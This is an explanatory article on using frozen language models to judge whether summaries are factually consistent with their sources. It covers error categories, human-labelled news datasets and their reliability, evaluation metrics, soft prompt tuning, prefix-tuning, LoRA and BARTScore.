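# Prompt Tuning a Frozen Language Model to Judge Factual Consistency

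## The task: deciding whether a summary is supported by its source

Automatic summarization uses a computer program to shorten a document while keeping its main content. Neural language models do this fluently, but their summaries can contain statements that the document does not support. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) reports that people who checked 2,250 news summaries from systems built between 2015 and 2020 found at least one such error in 60% of the summaries.

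A text is factually consistent with a source document if the source supports everything the text states. People can check this by reading both, but that takes time and money, so researchers have looked for ways to have language models do it. One family of methods keeps the model's weights fixed and changes only its input, either by wording the prompt carefully or by training a few extra input vectors.

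In an example from *CoP* (She, Geng and colleagues, 2022), a news article reports that a Mr Charney lost his position at the company he founded after complaints from employees and amid accusations that he misused company funds. The article then cites a statement by the board in a San Francisco court filing. The summary calls Charney "the former chief executive of the San Francisco court" and says he "has been cleared by a court in California".

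Annotators can label the summary at several levels of detail. At the token level (a token is a word or a piece of one), they mark "San", "Francisco", "court" and "cleared" as unsupported. They label the summary as a whole 0, for inconsistent, even though most of its words are supported. They also give it two category labels, one for a wrong entity and one for content from outside the article.

### Support, truth, fluency and coverage

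A summary is consistent if the article supports it, whether or not it is true. If a Californian court really did clear Charney a month after the article appeared, that part of the summary would be true but still inconsistent, because nothing in the article supports it. A summary that repeats a mistake in the article is consistent even though it is false. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) give a real example of a true but unsupported claim, in which a model correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016 though the article never mentioned the year. They call any unsupported content a "hallucination". It is intrinsic if it misrepresents material from the document (Charney running the court) and extrinsic if it adds something new (the acquittal).

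Counting true additions as errors is a convention, and Maynez and colleagues themselves argued that a summary may draw on correct background knowledge. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) has a separate label for names that are unsupported but correct. Most consistency datasets still count such additions as errors. In *SummaC* (2021), Laban, Schnabel and colleagues call a summary with such additions "accurate but inconsistent" and mark it inconsistent. The convention makes little practical difference for older systems, since Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong.

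Consistency is also separate from how well the summary reads and how much it covers. For example, "Charney founded the company" is consistent with the article but leaves out too much to be a useful summary. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) asked annotators to rate consistency alongside fluency (the quality of individual sentences), coherence (how the sentences build on each other) and relevance (whether the summary picks out the important content).

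Researchers mostly classify errors using the typology of Pagnoni and colleagues. In the table below, the entity and out-of-article examples come from the Charney summary; the others are invented to fit the same article.

| Category | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate (PredE) | the action or relation | Charney was promoted last year. |
| Entity (EntE) | who or what takes part | chief executive of the San Francisco court |
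| Circumstance (CircE) | time, place or manner | Charney was ousted ten years ago. |
| Coreference (CorefE) | what a pronoun refers to | Employees complained about Charney. They had founded the company. |
| Discourse link (LinkE) | order or cause between statements | Charney was ousted, and employees then complained. |
| Out of article (OutE) | the source lacks the information | cleared by a court |
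| Grammar (GramE) | the sentence has no clear meaning | Charney the ousted have filing. |

Other datasets classify errors differently. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) pools older datasets into AggreFact and lists sixteen error names from earlier work, some of which clearly overlap, such as "number" and "quantity".

### What the model computes, and what a prompt changes

A pretrained generative language model has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token. Its output is a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For a summarization model, the probability of the token in position *i* is

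$$P(y_i \mid X, y_{<i}; \theta)$$

where $X$ is the article, $y_{<i}$ is the summary up to that point, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training has set. To write a summary, a program picks a token, appends it and repeats. The same machinery can score a summary that already exists: the program feeds it in token by token and reads off the probability of each actual token. One would hope that "cleared" gets a low probability given the Charney article. It might, but clumsy or unusual wording also gets low probabilities, whether or not the article supports it.

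Full fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples and updates every number in $\theta$. A frozen model keeps $\theta$ fixed, so it has to be adapted to a new task through its input. A text prompt does this with ordinary words, such as "Does the article support the summary? Answer yes or no." A soft prompt instead adds a short sequence of trainable vectors to the input, which need not correspond to any words.

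Leaving $\theta$ frozen is appealing largely because labels are scarce and expensive. Full fine-tuning needs many labelled examples, but Laban and colleagues note in *SummaC* that consistency datasets typically contain no more than about two thousand summaries. To label each summary, someone must read a whole article and compare details. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, paid crowd workers $1 per summary and collected three opinions on each. Experts cost more, and *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) reports that human evaluation of even 100 samples per model can take weeks.

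Researchers avoided the cost of human labels by generating errors automatically. The training set for FactCC, an early consistency classifier, has a million article-summary pairs, half of them made inconsistent by rules such as negating a sentence. At Wang and colleagues' rate, three human opinions on each pair would have cost $3 million. But Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, found that simple synthetic errors do not resemble the ones models make on more abstractive data, and that detailed human labels train better detectors. The useful data is therefore limited to a few hundred or a few thousand human labels, which is a strong reason to want a method that can learn from so few.

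### The human-labelled sets

Nearly all the older labels are for summaries of news articles from two corpora. CNN/DailyMail pairs each article with bullet-point highlights, usually about three sentences in total, and models trained on it copy heavily from the article. XSum pairs each BBC article with a one-sentence summary.

| Set | Summaries | Annotators per summary | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
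| SummEval | 1,600, CNN/DailyMail | 5 crowd workers, 3 experts | four qualities, each from 1 to 5 |
| QAGS | 235 CNN/DailyMail, 239 XSum | 3 crowd workers | each sentence, yes or no |
| FRANK | 1,250 CNN/DailyMail, 1,000 XSum | 3 crowd workers | each sentence, plus error category |
| XSumFaith | 2,500, XSum | 3 trained annotators | unsupported spans of words |

Wang and colleagues collected the QAGS labels to test a metric of the same name, and Maynez and colleagues collected XSumFaith. The SummaC collection converts SummEval, FRANK, XSumFaith and three other sets (CoGenSumm, Polytope and the hand-labelled part of FactCC) into one format, with each summary labelled either consistent or inconsistent. The conversion involves choices, such as counting a SummEval summary as consistent only if every annotator gave it 5 out of 5.

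XSum is the harder corpus, largely because its makers took each article's opening sentence as the "summary" and removed it from the source text. Journalists put first names, dates and context in that sentence and don't repeat them. Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in 76.9% of these human-written sentences, so a model trained to imitate them learns to add unsupported content. In FRANK, 92% of XSum summaries contain an error, compared with 43% for CNN/DailyMail. The most common errors are out-of-article and entity errors in XSum, and entity and coreference errors in CNN/DailyMail.

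People struggle with XSum too. *FEQA* (2020) reports lower human agreement on XSum's abstractive summaries. For QAGS, Wang and colleagues put the opening sentence back into the article before asking for judgments, because the missing first names caused problems. A detail that appears only in that sentence can therefore count as supported in QAGS but unsupported in XSumFaith.

### Scoring a judge against human labels

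Where a judge returns a number, the usual test is its correlation with human scores. Pearson correlation measures how close the two sets of scores come to lying on a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1, though many papers multiply it by 100. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, and Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that both scorers put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders (ignoring ties). If people score three summaries 0, 0.5 and 1 and a model scores them −5, −4.9 and −1, both rank correlations are 1, while Pearson correlation is about 0.88.

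Pooling data can inflate these figures. XSum summaries are worse than CNN/DailyMail ones, so a metric that only tells the two corpora apart will correlate with human scores over the pooled data. Pagnoni and colleagues saw this with the FEQA metric. The fitted line sloped clearly over all the data but was almost flat within each combination of system and corpus. They therefore report partial correlations, which remove the effect of system and corpus.

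For yes-or-no answers plain accuracy is misleading, because the classes are so lopsided. In SummaC the share of consistent summaries runs from 6.6% in Polytope to 90.6% in SummEval. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on the consistent items and the accuracy on the inconsistent ones:

$$\text{BAcc} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

$TP$ is the number of consistent summaries the judge accepts, and $FN$ is the number it rejects. $TN$ is the number of inconsistent summaries it rejects, and $FP$ is the number it accepts. Suppose there are 1,000 summaries with SummEval's proportions, 906 consistent and 94 inconsistent. A judge that always answers "consistent" has 90.6% accuracy, but its balanced accuracy is ½(906/906 + 0/94), or 50%. A second judge that accepts 800 of the consistent summaries and rejects 60 of the inconsistent ones has a lower accuracy, 86%,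 but a higher balanced accuracy, 76%.

A judge that outputs a score needs a cut-off to decide whether a summary is supported. SummaC allows each method's cut-off to be set separately for each dataset using held-out validation labels, so even the results of a method with no training of its own may depend on some labels in this comparison.

### How far the labels can be trusted

All of this assumes the human labels are correct. The standard check is to measure how much annotators agree, using statistics such as Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

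In SummEval, agreement was 0.49 among the crowd workers and only 0.41 among the experts. The experts then reviewed the items where they differed by more than two points, with each other's scores in view, and their agreement rose to 0.71. Some of that gain came from correcting mistakes and some may have come from conformity, a risk Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge. More worrying, the average crowd score and the average expert score had a correlation close to 0. For consistency, the experts gave 5.0 to a summary that repeats words but gets its facts right and 2.0 to one with factual errors, while the crowd workers gave them 3.2 and 3.4. The crowd workers seem to have rated general quality on all four dimensions, which is why later work normally uses the expert scores alone. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of multilingual summarization, tried the same four dimensions, got agreement near zero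 and kept only coherence and consistency.

Annotators agree more when they are trained and asked narrower questions. Maynez and colleagues put their annotators through two pilot rounds and got kappas of 0.67 to 0.73 on individual words. Pagnoni and colleagues required a qualification test and asked about one sentence at a time, after a pilot with ratings of whole summaries gave lower agreement. Their kappa was 0.58 on whether a sentence is factual, and agreement between the majority vote and an expert was 0.86 on a sample of 201 items. Kappa fell to 0.39 on which category an error belongs to, so results broken down by category are less reliable. Agreement in QAGS is 0.51 for CNN/DailyMail and 0.34 for XSum. Polytope had only one annotator per summary, so agreement can't be computed.

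Tang, Fabbri and colleagues tested the effect of the protocol in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2022). Crowd workers judged four models' summaries of 100 articles from each corpus, either by rating each summary or by picking the most and least consistent of the four (best-worst scaling). The table gives alpha for individual summaries and, after the slash, split-half reliability, which is the correlation between the model scores computed from two halves of the annotations.

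| Protocol | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, 1 to 5 | 0.04 / 0.46 | 0.22 / 0.93 |
| Rating, 1 to 10 | 0.13 / 0.51 | 0.30 / 0.95 |
| Best-worst | 0.16 / 0.88 | 0.25 / 0.90 |
| Best-worst with size of gap | 0.29 / 0.92 | 0.31 / 0.93 |

Here XSum has the better agreement, the reverse of QAGS. Tang and colleagues attribute this to most CNN/DailyMail summaries earning a 4 or 5, which leaves little difference to agree on, while XSum quality varies widely. Agreement therefore depends on both the corpus and the annotation protocol. Individual workers' ratings also varied over time. When 43 workers redid their ratings a week later, the ratings changed by an average of 0.92 points on the five-point scale. The labels are much better for ranking summarization systems than for deciding whether a particular summary is consistent, which is the judge model's task.

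Agreement also cannot reveal mistakes that annotators share. Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, read AggreFact cases where GPT-4's answer differed from the label and found that annotators had missed errors in more than 7% of samples. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, took 160 XSumFaith items and had two experts review each one where the original label differed from the judgment of a group of language models. The labels differed in 39.4% of the items. The experts concluded that 16.9% of the 160 original labels were wrong, and the estimated lower bound for the full dataset is 11.6%. Nobody rechecked the items where the models' judgment matched the original label, so any errors they shared remain uncorrected.

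## How a soft prompt is trained: the T5 and GPT-2 experiments of 2021

Prompt tuning suits a task with so few labelled summaries because it trains only the soft prompt, which can be as small as a few thousand numbers. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) described the method in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* and tested it on models of five sizes.

### One training step

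Suppose the input consists of the Charney article, its summary and the question "Does the article support the summary?", and the correct answer is "no". A training step then goes as follows.

1. The model looks up each of the $n$ input tokens in its embedding table, which holds one vector of width $d$ for every token in the vocabulary. This gives a matrix $X_e$ with $n$ rows and $d$ columns.
2. The training program places $m$ extra vectors, the soft prompt $S$, in front of those rows.
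3. The frozen model processes all $m+n$ rows like any other input and outputs a probability for each answer token $y_t$.
4. The program computes the loss, which is large when the correct answer has a low probability:

$$\mathcal{L}(S) = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid [S; X_e], y_{<t}; \theta)$$

5. Backpropagation works out how a small change to each number in $S$ would change the loss, and the program moves $S$ a little in the direction that lowers it. The weights $\theta$ stay as they were.

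If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. Once training has raised that probability to 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. The program repeats these steps over all the labelled examples, with the same $S$ in front of each.

A text prompt also adds rows to the input, but each row must be the vector of an actual token. Rewording the prompt can therefore only select from these fixed vectors, while gradient descent can shift a soft prompt's vectors by any amount in any direction. The trained vectors are hard to interpret, though Lester and colleagues found that the words nearest to a trained vector often include the answer labels.

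A soft prompt of $m$ vectors, each of width $d$, has $m \times d$ numbers. The largest model in the study has 11 billion weights and uses vectors of width 4,096, so a prompt of five vectors has 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 numbers. Training takes more compute than the prompt's small size implies, because the gradient has to pass back through every frozen layer to reach the input. On one yes-or-no task, the largest model needed about 21 minutes on average to train a single vector and nearly four hours to train 100, using 16 of Google's TPU v3 chips.

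### T5: the gap closes with size

T5 is a family of Google models, ranging from 77 million to 11 billion parameters, in which an encoder reads the input and a decoder writes the output. Google had pretrained the five models to fill gaps in text, with special marker tokens in both input and output. Lester and colleagues suspected that a soft prompt could not override this training, so before freezing the weights, they trained all of them for another 100,000 steps on continuing ordinary text. Without this step, several mid-sized models never learned to output a valid label on many tasks and scored 0% on them, though the 11-billion-parameter model did well either way.

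The main test was SuperGLUE, a set of eight English language-understanding tasks with between 250 and about 100,000 training examples each. Lester and colleagues trained a separate soft prompt of 100 vectors for each task. On the smaller models, soft prompts did worse than full fine-tuning. The gap shrank as the models grew, and at 11 billion parameters soft prompts matched a stronger baseline, a model fully fine-tuned on all eight tasks together. They also did far better than text prompts with a few worked examples. T5 with 783 million parameters and a soft prompt beat GPT-3 with a few-shot text prompt, although GPT-3 is over 220 times larger.

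RTE is the SuperGLUE task most like judging consistency, since the model must decide whether one short text follows from another. Five soft prompts, each trained on the same 2,490 examples, averaged 92.6% accuracy with the largest model. This is encouraging because consistency datasets are about this size, but news articles are much longer than RTE passages.

These scores are probably slightly too high. Lester and colleagues used the development set both to decide when to stop training and to report results, and for one task that set has only 56 examples, so a single answer is worth 1.8 points. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that earlier claims of parity with full fine-tuning had the same weakness and rarely included significance tests.

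Prompt length and starting values mattered mostly for the smaller models. Lester and colleagues tried prompts of 1, 5, 20, 100 and 150 vectors. Most models needed more than one vector, though the largest did well with just one, and going beyond 20 brought only marginal gains. They also tried initializing the vectors with random numbers, the embeddings of common words, and the embeddings of the answer labels. The labels worked best and random numbers worst, but the difference disappeared at 11 billion parameters.

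A soft prompt might also generalize better than full fine-tuning because it has fewer trainable parameters with which to fit quirks of the training data. To test this, Lester and colleagues trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and evaluated on other question-answering datasets without further training. The scores are averages over three runs of F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer.

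| Test set | Source of text | Full fine-tuning | Soft prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Wikipedia | 94.9 | 94.8 | −0.1 |
| TextbookQA | textbooks | 54.3 | 66.8 | +12.5 |
| BioASQ | biomedicine | 77.9 | 79.1 | +1.2 |
| RACE | exams | 59.8 | 60.7 | +0.9 |
| RE | Wikipedia | 88.4 | 88.8 | +0.4 |
| DuoRC | films | 68.9 | 67.7 | −1.2 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | 68.9 | 67.1 | −1.8 |

The advantage comes almost entirely from TextbookQA; the average difference over the other five new datasets is −0.1. In a second test, on detecting paraphrases, the soft prompt was 3.2 points more accurate when trained on questions from the website Quora and tested on news sentences, but only 0.5 points more accurate in the other direction. This is some evidence that soft prompts transfer better, but not enough to rely on when moving a judge from news to, say, medical summaries.

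### Prefix-tuning and P-tuning

Prompt tuning adds trained vectors only at the input, and the frozen layers compute everything after that. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, instead placed trainable vectors at every layer. Each layer of a transformer has an attention step, which compares the current position with a "key" for each earlier position and mixes in the matching "values". Prefix-tuning adds $m$ trained keys and values, each of width $d$, to this step in each of the $L$ layers, for a total of $2 \times m \times L \times d$ trained numbers. For the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 24 layers of width 1,024, a prefix of ten positions has 491,520 numbers, or roughly 0.1% of the model.

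Training these numbers directly was unstable, so Li and Liang trained a smaller matrix and a feedforward network that expands it into the prefix. After training, only the prefix is needed.

The prefix-tuning experiments tested text generation. GPT-2 described data tables in words, and BART, an encoder-decoder model, summarized XSum articles. With all the training data, the prefix roughly matched full fine-tuning on tables but did worse on summaries. Its summaries scored 35.05 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, against 37.25 for full fine-tuning. Increasing the share of trained parameters to 2% raised the score to 36.05.

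Li and Liang's results on much smaller training sets matter most when labels are scarce. They drew random samples of 50, 100, 200 and 500 examples and trained ten models for each size and method. On the table task, the prefix scored an average of 2.9 points higher than full fine-tuning on BLEU, another overlap measure, and its lead narrowed as the training set grew. In one example, the table listed a coffee shop's customer rating as average. The fully fine-tuned models trained on 100 or 200 examples wrote that it was low, while the prefix models trained on the same amounts did not make this error. Calling the rating low is a consistency error, but this is one hand-picked example, and BLEU does not measure consistency.

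Li and Liang also tried training vectors at the input only, which is essentially prompt tuning. BLEU fell from 69.7 to 62.2 with ten vectors, and twenty did no better. Model size may explain the difference from the T5 results, since the GPT-2 model was small and small T5 models struggled too. The task may also matter, because getting a model to write a whole description is harder than getting it to choose between a few labels. A judge that answers yes or no is closer to the T5 setting.

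P-tuning, also from 2021, interleaves trainable vectors with the input in a pattern that a person designs, according to Lester and colleagues, whereas prompt tuning puts them at the front. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that an additional neural network produces the vectors. The original version had to update the model's weights as well to get strong SuperGLUE results, so those results don't show what P-tuning can do with a frozen model.

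### LoRA and the comparisons of 2025 and 2026

Prompt tuning is now a minority choice. Most people who want to adapt a model cheaply use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which also leaves the original weights frozen but trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix $W$ with $p$ rows and $q$ columns, the adapted matrix is

$$W' = W + AB^\top$$

where $A$ has $p$ rows, $B$ has $q$ rows, and both have only $r$ columns. The number $r$ is called the rank. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, but at rank 8 the correction takes just (4,096 + 4,096) × 8 = 65,536 trainable numbers. Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, point out a practical advantage: after training, one can add the correction to $W$ and run the model at its usual speed, whereas a soft prompt makes every input longer.

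On small datasets, LoRA performs nearly as well as full fine-tuning. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports equal performance on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, with LoRA falling behind once the data exceeded its capacity. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) mentions a gap on hard programming and mathematics tasks. A few thousand consistency labels should be well within LoRA's capacity.

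*Beyond LoRA* (2026), by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, sampled 20,834 model descriptions that mention exactly one light adaptation method. In 98.4% of them, that method was LoRA. The company suspects that LoRA's popularity is partly self-reinforcing, because the most widely used method also gets the most tutorials and software support. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists prompt tuning as "niche" and weaker than LoRA on complex tasks.

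In the broadest recent comparison, soft prompts did much worse than LoRA. *PEFT-Bench* (Belanec, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) adapted Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to 27 datasets. LoRA averaged 80.1, P-tuning 51.7, prompt tuning 50.0 and prefix-tuning 45.9. Prompt tuning did worse than the unadapted model on 21 of the 27 datasets. On RTE, it scored 68.7, against 69.7 for the unadapted model and 85.7 for LoRA.

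Much of prompt tuning's failure here may be due to the training settings. Belanec and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 for every method and acknowledge doing little tuning. Lester and colleagues had used 0.3, though with a different optimizer. The soft prompts in PEFT-Bench started as the embeddings of 100 random tokens, and at so low a rate they may have stayed close to random, putting noise in front of every question. But the low rate can't be the whole explanation, because it was also Li and Liang's default for prefix-tuning, which did even worse in PEFT-Bench.

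Soft prompts can do much better when trained with more care. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, used the same optimizer with a learning rate 100 times higher. It trained soft prompts to find objects in specialist images, such as aerial photographs, using ten labelled images per domain. One to three trained vectors reached an average precision of 14.2 out of 100, the same as the best of six LoRA ranks, with about 24,000 times fewer trained parameters. That LoRA version also lost 35% of its accuracy on a separate test of general visual questions, while the soft prompt lost none because it can be left out for other tasks. In a comparison on a subset of the domains, placing the vectors between the image and the text scored 10.0, against 8.4 for placing them at the front. Results also varied by 20 to 28% between random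 seeds, and the main scores come from single runs, so the tie with LoRA is approximate.

In *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer using Prefix-Based Adaptation* (2025), models trained on English data did up to 4–6% better in other languages with prefix-tuning than with LoRA. One of the tasks was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The comparison limited LoRA to rank 4 to equalize the number of trained parameters, though in practice people can use a higher rank.

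Hugging Face's *Parameter efficient fine-tuning methods* recommends starting with a text prompt, training a soft prompt if the model can already do the task, and moving on to LoRA or similar methods if that is not enough. This seems reasonable for judging consistency. A model that can already compare a summary with an article may only need steering towards the annotators' standard. The first attempt to steer a model this way with a soft prompt, in the CoP study of 2022, trained 0.02% of the parameters. If the model cannot make the comparison, a few trained vectors are unlikely to teach it.

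### What using a soft prompt requires

Training a soft prompt requires gradients through the whole model, so it needs either open weights or a provider that runs the training. The trained prompt cannot be entered through a text-only interface, because its vectors cannot be written as text. Soft prompts can be hard to work with even when the weights are open. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) reports that they were the hardest of three methods to train and evaluate, partly because vLLM, a widely used program for running models, had model-specific problems with vector inputs.

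One frozen model can be used with many soft prompts. Full fine-tuning requires a separate 42 GiB copy of the largest T5 for each task, while a five-vector prompt takes about 80 kilobytes at four bytes per number. The same running model could judge news summaries with one soft prompt and meeting summaries with another, even in the same batch. It can also apply several soft prompts to the same item and take a majority vote. Lester and colleagues did this with five prompts per task and scored 91.3 on SuperGLUE, compared with an average of 90.5 for the individual prompts. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) gives low adaptation and deployment costs as the main attraction of soft prompts for judge models.

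The vectors generally fit only the model they were trained on. A model with a different width cannot take them as input, and one with the same width but different weights will process them differently. Closely related models may be a partial exception. In the object-detection study, vectors trained on one Qwen model still added 0.8 points on a newer one, compared with a gain over untrained prompts of 1.7 to 3.4 points on their own model. Replacing the judge model will therefore probably require training the soft prompt again, which is possible only if the labelled examples have been kept.

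## BARTScore: adding phrases to a likelihood score

Text prompts, by contrast, need no training. Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021) tested them in *BARTSCORE* with a metric of the same name. BARTScore is a likelihood score, computed from the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens of an existing text. Adding phrases like "in short" moved the scores closer to human judgments of whether a summary captures the key content, but further from human judgments of consistency.

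### How the score works

Yuan and colleagues reasoned that a good summary should be easy to generate from its source, so a model should give it a high probability. They used BART, the encoder-decoder model from the prefix-tuning experiments. With the article in the encoder, a program reads off the probability of each token of the existing summary, a procedure called forced decoding. The score is a weighted sum of the logarithms:

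$$\text{BARTScore} = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \omega_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x; \theta)$$

Here $x$ is the input text, $y$ is the text to be scored, $m$ is the number of tokens in $y$, and $\omega_t$ is the weight of token $t$. Yuan and colleagues gave every token the same weight after finding that other schemes, including one that ignored very common words, did no better. *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) gives the weight as $1/m$, which makes the score an average per token. Without averaging, long summaries would score low just for being long.

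Take two possible summaries of the Charney article. The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Summary | Probability of each word | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|
| Charney was ousted last year | 0.5, 0.6, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 | −0.69 |
| Charney was cleared last year | 0.5, 0.6, 0.02, 0.2, 0.9 | −1.37 |

Scores closer to zero are better, so the supported summary ranks higher. Most of the difference comes from the word "cleared", which is improbable given an article about Charney's removal.

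The choice of $x$ and $y$ depends on the task. For factual consistency, $x$ is the article and $y$ is the summary. For translation, Yuan and colleagues scored the output given a human reference translation, scored the reference given the output, and averaged the two scores.

They also tested three sets of weights: the original BART, a version fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail summaries, and that version fine-tuned further on 30,000 paraphrase examples. None was trained on human ratings, and the weights stayed fixed during scoring.

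### The phrase experiment

To score a summary given its article, Yuan and colleagues used a synonym website to expand the phrase "in summary" into a set of 70. The set includes "in short" and "to sum up", and odder choices such as "laconically" and "bringing up the rear". The program placed each phrase before the summary in the decoder, calculated a score, and averaged all 70 scores. The researchers did not train a soft prompt, but they had first tried an automatic search for prompts made of ordinary tokens, and those prompts did worse.

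Running dozens of phrases over the larger translation datasets would have taken too much computation, so BARTScore used data from a 2018 translation competition to choose a single phrase, "such as", and tested it on the 2019 data.

One of the consistency tests, Rank19, has 373 source sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence. A metric's accuracy on Rank19 is the share of pairs in which it scores the correct sentence higher. The other tests below measure how well a metric's scores correlate with human scores.

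| Test | Measure | No phrase | With phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| German-English translation | Kendall | 0.205 | 0.238 |
| Six other languages into English, average | Kendall | 0.352 | 0.353 |
| Informativeness, SummEval | Spearman | 0.313 | 0.368 |
| Consistency, SummEval | Spearman | 0.401 | 0.378 |
| Consistency, Rank19 | accuracy | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Consistency, QAGS-CNN | Pearson | 0.735 | 0.719 |
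| Consistency, QAGS-XSum | Pearson | 0.184 | 0.094 |

Adding phrases lowered all four consistency results. On Rank19, BARTScore put about 15 more pairs in the wrong order, whereas without phrases it had almost matched the human accuracy of 0.839. On QAGS-XSum, a weak correlation fell by half. In bootstrap tests, which recompute a result on many random resamples of the data, the best version without phrases was significantly better on all four sets than the version with phrases.

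The gains depend on the language pair and the baseline. Adding "such as" helped with German but changed the scores for the other six language pairs by at most 0.005. The 0.055 gain in informativeness (SummEval's relevance rating) is relative to the paraphrase-trained version. The gain is only 0.012 relative to the version trained only on news summaries, which scored 0.356 without any phrase.

Yuan and colleagues also found that almost all of the individual phrases improved agreement on measures of shared meaning, such as informativeness, but only a few improved agreement on consistency. The effect on fluency and coherence was hard to predict.

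Wording alone can raise or lower a frozen model's agreement with people, since the weights, texts and human labels were the same with and without the phrases. The choice of weights had a larger effect. Fine-tuning BART on news summaries raised its Rank19 accuracy from 0.684 to 0.836, a change almost four times as large as the loss from adding phrases.

The comparison between translation and consistency is also uneven. The translation test used the best phrase, as chosen using human judgments, while the consistency tests averaged all 70 phrases. A few phrases helped with consistency, so choosing one on a validation set might have avoided the loss or even brought a small gain.

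### Why a phrase might help with meaning but not support

The experiment does not establish why the phrases affected the two kinds of judgment differently, so this explanation is an inference. A phrase like "in other words" usually comes before a restatement, so it may raise the probability of text that covers the same content as the input. Informativeness and translation quality depend on that shared content, but whether an article supports a summary can depend on a single word. "In short, Charney was ousted" and "In short, Charney was cleared" are both natural continuations, and the phrase does not make the model check the verb against the article.

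The results for paraphrase training fit this explanation fairly well. Training BART to restate text raised its average translation correlation from 0.317 to 0.331, but lowered Rank19 accuracy from 0.836 to 0.788 and the QAGS-XSum correlation from 0.184 to 0.074. Yuan and colleagues point out that a summary is generally not a paraphrase of its document. However, the same training slightly improved the consistency result on SummEval, from 0.382 to 0.401.

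Part of the loss may occur because the formula averages over all the text in the decoder, including the added phrase, so the phrase's own probability affects the score. Suppose a three-token phrase has a total log probability of −12, and two summaries both average −1 per token. With the phrase in front, a 60-token summary scores −72/63, or −1.14, while a 20-token summary scores −32/23, or −1.39. The shorter summary loses more because of its length, regardless of whether the article supports it. The phrase's probability also varies from article to article, which adds noise when comparing summaries of different articles. Both effects are stronger for short texts, and the largest loss was on XSum, whose summaries are one sentence long.

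### Likelihood also rewards expected wording

A deeper problem, with or without added phrases, is that BARTScore cannot separate the article's effect on a token's probability from the model's general preference for fluent text. For example, a third summary of the Charney article, "Previous year saw Charney ousted", is clumsy but supported. With invented token probabilities of 0.01, 0.2, 0.05, 0.3 and 0.3, it scores −2.32, well below the −1.37 of the false but smooth "Charney was cleared last year". She et al. criticized BARTScore for this problem and tried to cancel out the preference for fluent text by scoring each summary twice.

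A model can also make the reverse mistake and give a false word a high probability because the word is common. Xie, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation*, give the example of an article about red maple leaves. If "green leaves" was common in the training data, the model may still give "green" a high probability. The paper also warns that easy tokens such as conjunctions can dominate an average, although Yuan and colleagues had found that ignoring common words did not help.

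One way to see how much the article contributes is to run the model again with an empty source, as *HaRiM+* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2022) does. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.3 with the article. If its probability without the article is 0.05, the article made it more likely, but if it is still 0.3, the article contributed nothing. BARTScore gives the word −1.20 in both cases, while *HaRiM+* subtracts a penalty that is larger in the second. *HaRiM+* also keeps the ordinary likelihood, because Son and colleagues found that it helps to capture qualities beyond consistency, such as fluency.

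*BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence that BARTScore mixes support with other qualities. Annotators took human-written CNN/DailyMail summaries and introduced one error into each with as small an edit as possible, producing 889 pairs of original and edited summaries. In one task they had to make a particular type of error, and in the other they could choose the type. BARTScore gave the edited summary the lower score in 91.9% of pairs in the first task and 93.4% in the second, the best result of 12 metrics.

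Ma and colleagues then tested how well the metrics separate correct from incorrect summaries across different articles. They used ROC AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct summary scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 50%. BARTScore scored only 60.1% and 57.4%. QAFactEval, which generates questions about the summary and checks the answers against the article, scored 71.5% and 71.2%, even though it ordered fewer of the pairs correctly.

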